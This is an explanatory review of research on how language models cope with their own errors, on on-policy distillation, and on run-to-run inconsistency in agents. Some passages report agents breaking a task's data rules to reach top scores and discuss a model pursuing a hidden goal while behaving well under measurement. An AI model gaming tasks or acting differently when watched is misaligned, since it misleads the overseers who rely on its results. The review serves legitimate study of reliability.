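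Continuations of real text scored only about 1% better than continuations of the model's own text on standard measures of overlap with real text, and this advantage did not grow as the opening got longer. After 60-word openings, human raters also found little difference, giving average quality scores of 3.61 out of 5 for continuations of real text and 3.59 for continuations of the model's own.

Deliberate damage did more harm. Replacing 30% of the words in a real opening with random ones lowered the overlap score by about 10%. When the researchers shuffled the opening's words, the harm shrank as the model wrote more before they scored its text. They call this "self-recovery".

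The effect may look small partly because the overlap score is insensitive. In a second test, the researchers measured how far the model's next-word probabilities were from those of the source that had generated its training text. Shuffling the opening raised this error by nearly 90%, but worsened the overlap score by only 6% to 10%. Openings written by the model raised the error by only 1% to 3%, so the effect is still small on a more sensitive measure, at least for openings of up to about 100 words.

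He et al. point out that a model that ignores all previous text would pass their tests perfectly, because mistakes in that text couldn't affect it. The tests also concern open-ended writing, where a continuation can be good even if an earlier sentence is false.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes matter more in a task with exact answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without a chain of thought, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

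If a model is right with the same probability p in every turn, the number of turns it can complete with a 50% chance of no mistakes is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per turn, H is 69 turns, and at 99.9% it is 693. An H of 15 would mean an accuracy of only about 95.5%. In the experiment, accuracy started higher and fell as the task went on.

The fall could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in which they controlled the share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models lost less accuracy as the text grew, and the largest were still almost perfect after 100 turns. The more errors the researchers put in, the less accurate the next answer became, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

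Suppose a model errs in 1% of turns while its record is clean, and in 5% of turns once the record contains an error. Over 100 turns, it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%.

Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect. Their accuracy after 100 turns was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began with less of the old text. For models without reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped, but this works only when the task doesn't require older information.

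These errors were artificial, so the usual caution about inserted text applies. The researchers also looked for the same pattern in logs of failed runs by language model agents. They estimate that 20% of failures in a test of general assistants resemble it, as do 33% in online shopping and 48% in a simulated household. This evidence is weaker, because an agent may repeat a mistake for the same reason it first made it, even if the record of the first mistake has no influence.

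Later work found that reasoning does not always solve the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the text lowered performance by 10% to 20%. New attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to those in the failed ones. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect. Models with a severe form of the problem could make their work worse by repeatedly revising it.

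The difference may lie in what the model has to ignore. In the running-total task, a reasoning model can recompute the sum from the original words and ignore the wrong totals. A whole failed attempt also gives the model a method, and following it leads to a similar error. Von Recum and colleagues' models usually had to reject only one wrong step after a correct beginning, which is easier. In imitation learning, how much a mistake hurts performance depends on how easily the expert can recover from it, and the same seems to hold here.

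### On-policy distillation

One remedy for a model that handles its own mistakes badly is to train it on text that contains them. On-policy distillation does this by training a "student" model on its own text, with guidance from a stronger "teacher". In the older, off-policy form, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text, so it gets no practice continuing its own flawed text.

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the on-policy method back to imitation learning, and it closely resembles DAgger with the teacher as the expert. *OPRD* (2026) describes one training step as follows:

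1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. Both models process this response. At each position, each gives its probabilities for the next token, based on what the student has written up to there.
3. The program adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.

The updated student generates the texts for the next training step, so they change along with its behaviour. The student also gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward for the final answer doesn't show where a response went wrong.

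The usual training objective is the reverse KL divergence, the average of log(π_student / π_teacher) over the student's own texts. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this strongly penalises text that is improbable under the teacher, but hardly penalises the student for omitting text that the teacher might write. For example, if there are two possible words, and the student uses the first half the time while the teacher uses it 1% of the time, the divergence is 1.61. If those frequencies are swapped, it is 0.64.

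Reported gains from on-policy distillation are mixed. *DistillLens* (2026) compared methods on five sets of instructions and found that on-policy distillation gave better results than off-policy distillation but usually trained more slowly, partly because the student has to generate new text throughout training. But in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), carefully tuned off-policy methods did about as well as on-policy distillation at combining the skills of several expert models in one student.

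The theory allows for both results. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) argues that the error of off-policy distillation can grow with the square of the text's length in the worst case. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the total cost of a cloned policy grows in the same way with the length of the task.

Off-policy training can also keep whole texts close to the teacher's if the error per token is small enough. The KL divergence between the teacher's texts and the student's is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the teacher's texts. If it is 0.00001 per token, the total for 1,000 tokens is 0.01, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(0.01/2), or about 7%. At 0.001 per token, the total is 1 and the limit is about 71%, which is too loose to guarantee much. On-policy training should therefore help most when texts are long and the student still differs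 noticeably from its teacher.

But if the student differs too much from the teacher, its text is off-policy for the teacher. When the student's response contains a failed attempt, the teacher's next-token probabilities may show the same drag that Cheng and colleagues measured. The student also gets no direct practice with good ideas that it never writes. Zhao and colleagues note that outside text can introduce such ideas, while training on the model's own text improves its behaviour in the states it already reaches. A weak student may therefore need to learn first from the teacher's text and later from corrections to its own.

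## How consistent language models are when a task is repeated

A language model given the same task twice may act differently and get different results, even if nobody inserts text into its reasoning. Training on reward doesn't rule this out, because different paths can earn the same return, and a model can keep the same average success rate while solving a particular task only some of the time.

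### How identical runs diverge

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software. They ran each model with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token). They ran every combination ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

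Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it, even though a model at that setting always takes its most probable token. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. Runs still differ at temperature 0 because rounding errors depend on how a server groups its calculations, and a tiny difference can reverse a near tie between two tokens.

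In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of two runs were identical, and then the wording of the plan differed slightly. In one run, the model searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. In the other, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task. The model reached every state in both runs through its own actions, so all of these states were on-trajectory, but another run may not visit them or end the same way.

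The variation is concentrated in some of the tasks. These figures follow from the success rates that Bjarnason and colleagues report for five attempts at each task:

| Model | Success rate per run | All five runs fail | Mixed results | All five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 47.1% | 37.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, all five runs would succeed on only 0.5% of tasks and all five would fail on 12%. Instead, it is fairly predictable on most tasks and unpredictable on the rest. Policy churn is similarly uneven across states.

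### Agreement between runs in newer agents

When agents repeat a task, they are more consistent in which tools they use, and in what order, than in the inputs they give those tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks that required tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but 0.69 for the inputs. If an agent books a meeting in every run but on different days, only the second score falls.

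*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports results for 15 models, with five runs per task. It scores the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. All the models scored low, including those released in 2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

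Similarity scores need a baseline. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) recorded which tools a model called, without executing the calls. At temperature 0, two runs of the same task in the same language had an average similarity of 0.84. But unrelated runs agreed more than half the time by chance, and short runs scored higher than long ones.

Weak agents can also look consistent because they always fail. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins, and each agent attempted each of 18 tasks twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on five tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on six. Their scores differed between runs by an average of about 15 percentage points for Astra and 16 for Opus. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had smaller differences, but only because they scored near zero in both runs. When the agents received guidance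 about the circuit's function, the average difference between runs fell to 11 points for Astra and 7 for Opus.

The average over a whole benchmark is steadier than the result on any one task, because random differences partly cancel. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a web programming test three times. Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for two older Claude models. These figures don't show whether Fable 5 succeeded on the same tasks each time.

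In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times to see the full range of results. The score was the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores within a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 among the six averages. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably improved the program, but three attempts were far too few to tell which combination was better.

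Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. At that rate (3.2%), a tester who looks at three runs has a 91% chance of seeing no violation. A reviewer who picks the highest-scoring run from a larger set may well pick one that broke the rules.

### Repeated errors and scattered errors

A model with a given error rate may make the same mistake every time or a different one in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two cases by dividing the error on each question into two parts:

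error = bias² + variance.

On a question with four options, for example, each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right one. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their average. The variance share, which the researchers call "error-incoherence", is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if all the error comes from variation.

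Suppose two models answer ten questions many times, and both are right 40% of the time. The first always answers four questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other six. The second gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time on every question.

| Model | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
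| Repeats its answers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Scatters its answers | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The main results use a version based on KL divergence, but squared distances gave the same patterns. In summer 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tests included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

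The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance in those results comes from changes to the prompt. The SWE-bench and safety results come from repeating the same prompts.

Across the tests, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. The researchers split answers to the same question at the median length. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had a much higher variance share, although both halves were about equally accurate. Changing the settings to let models reason for longer, however, slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4.

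Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error due to variance. With larger Qwen3 models, that share fell on easy general knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as models grew, but variance fell more slowly on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks always chose their most probable output, so runs differed only in their starting points and the variance does not measure disagreement between identical runs.

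Averaging several answers reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging groups of eight answers would reduce the second model's variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and its variance share from 60% to 16%, while the first model would gain nothing. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions. They note that averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

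### The dispute over the variance share

Hägele and colleagues see the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. Critics replied that the variance share doesn't show whether a model pursues a goal. A small model may repeat a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, which counts as bias but involves no goal. A model with a goal may also vary its actions on purpose, as a good rock-paper-scissors player does.

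Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, clarified that the measure covers only the make-up of errors, not how total error changes with ability or how consistent successful runs are. He also argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would keep producing the same unintended outcome, which would appear as bias. That holds only if the model acts on its goal during the test, and critics worry that it might behave well while being measured.

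This clarification changes how we should read the results on model size, because a model can get a higher variance share by learning the right answer, without becoming less consistent. Suppose one model gives the right answer 95% of the time and a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, while another gives the right answer 5% of the time and that wrong answer 95% of the time. Both repeat themselves equally often and have a variance of 0.095. But variance makes up 95% of the first model's total error of 0.1, and only 5% of the second model's total error of 1.9. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Hot Mess data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size.

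The link with reasoning length is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. Models reason for longer on harder questions, where they also make more mistakes. Splitting the answers to each question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but critics suggested that a long argument may be able to support more of the options than a short one. The answers would then scatter because of the question, even if the extra reasoning did no harm. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows that pooled data can mislead. Across all tasks, coding agents' failed runs were longer than their successful ones, but on the same task, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

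Another criticism is that variance combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up something it needs, or resolve a conflict between two instructions differently each time. Experimenters could check whether the agent lost track of an instruction by repeating it just before the decision, and whether it failed to look something up by prompting it to gather information.

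Some variation may not be a failure. Graham and colleagues point out that a model may give different answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions to avoid both problems, asked each one 20 times, and had another language model group the answers into incompatible positions. Answers from the ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, where 1 means all the answers are compatible and 2 means an even split between two positions. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so it doesn't prove that the models are consistent in general.

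### Testing whether unfamiliar states cause the variation

Hägele and colleagues didn't measure how familiar the models were with the states they reached, so their study can't show whether unfamiliarity causes the variance. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether the models had trained on similar situations. Counting earlier visits to the same state wouldn't be enough, because almost every long text is new.

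Narrow extra training may make a model less consistent. GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times it was asked to describe itself, but a version that Graham and colleagues had trained further on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Two other models became inconsistent after training on politically slanted economics, and mixing ordinary data into that training restored their consistency. These results would make sense if narrow training leaves behaviour on other subjects poorly controlled. But the two least consistent models also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a mathematics test, so a general loss of ability could explain some of the inconsistency.

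Unfamiliar states can also make errors more consistent. KataGo repeatedly lost to the same ring attack, and Charniak's agents kept heading for places where the star used to be. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), agents that work through a computer's command line attempted original and altered versions of the same tasks five times each. The alterations substantially lowered success rates, and telling the agents about the changes recovered much of the loss. But success rates don't show whether the agents repeated an outdated strategy or tried something different in each run.

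An experiment could separate familiarity from difficulty by training two copies of a model on different tasks:

1. Prepare two sets of long tasks that use different tools, and train one copy on each set.
2. Run both copies 30 times on new tasks of both kinds, with identical prompts and settings.
3. For each copy, measure how often its runs agree on their actions and on the final result.

If unfamiliarity causes the variation, each copy should vary more when it uses the tools it didn't train on. If difficulty is the cause, both copies should vary most on the same tasks. The researchers could also add routine steps to some tasks to test the effect of length separately.

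A comparison of the two copies' consistency would need to account for their success rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to 0.09 when the success rate p rises from 50% to 90%. A copy could therefore look more consistent when using its own tools because it succeeds more often with them. Comparing tasks on which the two copies have similar success rates would reduce this problem, as would checking whether a copy's failed runs all fail in the same way.
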